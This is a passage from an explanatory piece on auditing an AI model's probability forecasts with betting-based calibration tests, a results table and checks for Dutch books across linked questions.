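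The company must also disclose how many versions it has tested. An overconfident version has roughly a one in ten chance of not triggering the alarm. If the company tries 30 equally bad versions, each on new questions, the chance that at least one doesn't trigger it is above 90%.

### What each result would justify

| Alarm | Beats the baseline | What users may do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
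| No | Yes | act on the forecasts for questions of this kind | errors of about five points, and rare events |
| No | No | use the long-run frequency instead | whether the model knows something that 600 questions couldn't reveal |
| Yes | Yes | use the forecasts after relabelling them | whether the same correction suits the next version |
| Yes | No | ignore the stated numbers | whether relabelled forecasts would beat the baseline on new questions |

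When there is no alarm and the model beats the baseline, the reversed bets strengthen the case for its reliability. Over 600 questions, the calibrated model's results would very probably refute both the hypothesis that it is overconfident by ten points and the hypothesis that it is underconfident by ten points. The auditor could then report that the model's errors on such questions average less than ten points, which is a better basis for trust than the lack of an alarm from the other bettors. The report should also include the highest total the betting fund reached. A peak of $12 does not mean the model failed, but it is a reason to continue the test.

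If a betting strategy that follows the market price profits from the model's forecasts, users should consult the market as well. If the profitable strategy uses only the model's own probabilities, it is enough to replace each one with a corrected probability. In either case, the auditor should estimate the correction on one set of questions and check it on another.

The linked questions matter when users combine several answers. If they reveal Dutch books but the alarm doesn't go off, single answers may still be calibrated, but users shouldn't subtract one answer from another or base a plan on several answers from separate chats. If the alarm goes off but the linked answers are coherent, the model's forecasts are consistent but mistaken, and rewording the question won't fix them.

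The audit can check the forecasts for events in the 2030s and for the conditional questions only by using the linked questions. If the linked questions produce no Dutch book, those forecasts are, in Kato's words, "not refuted", but that is no reason to rely on them.
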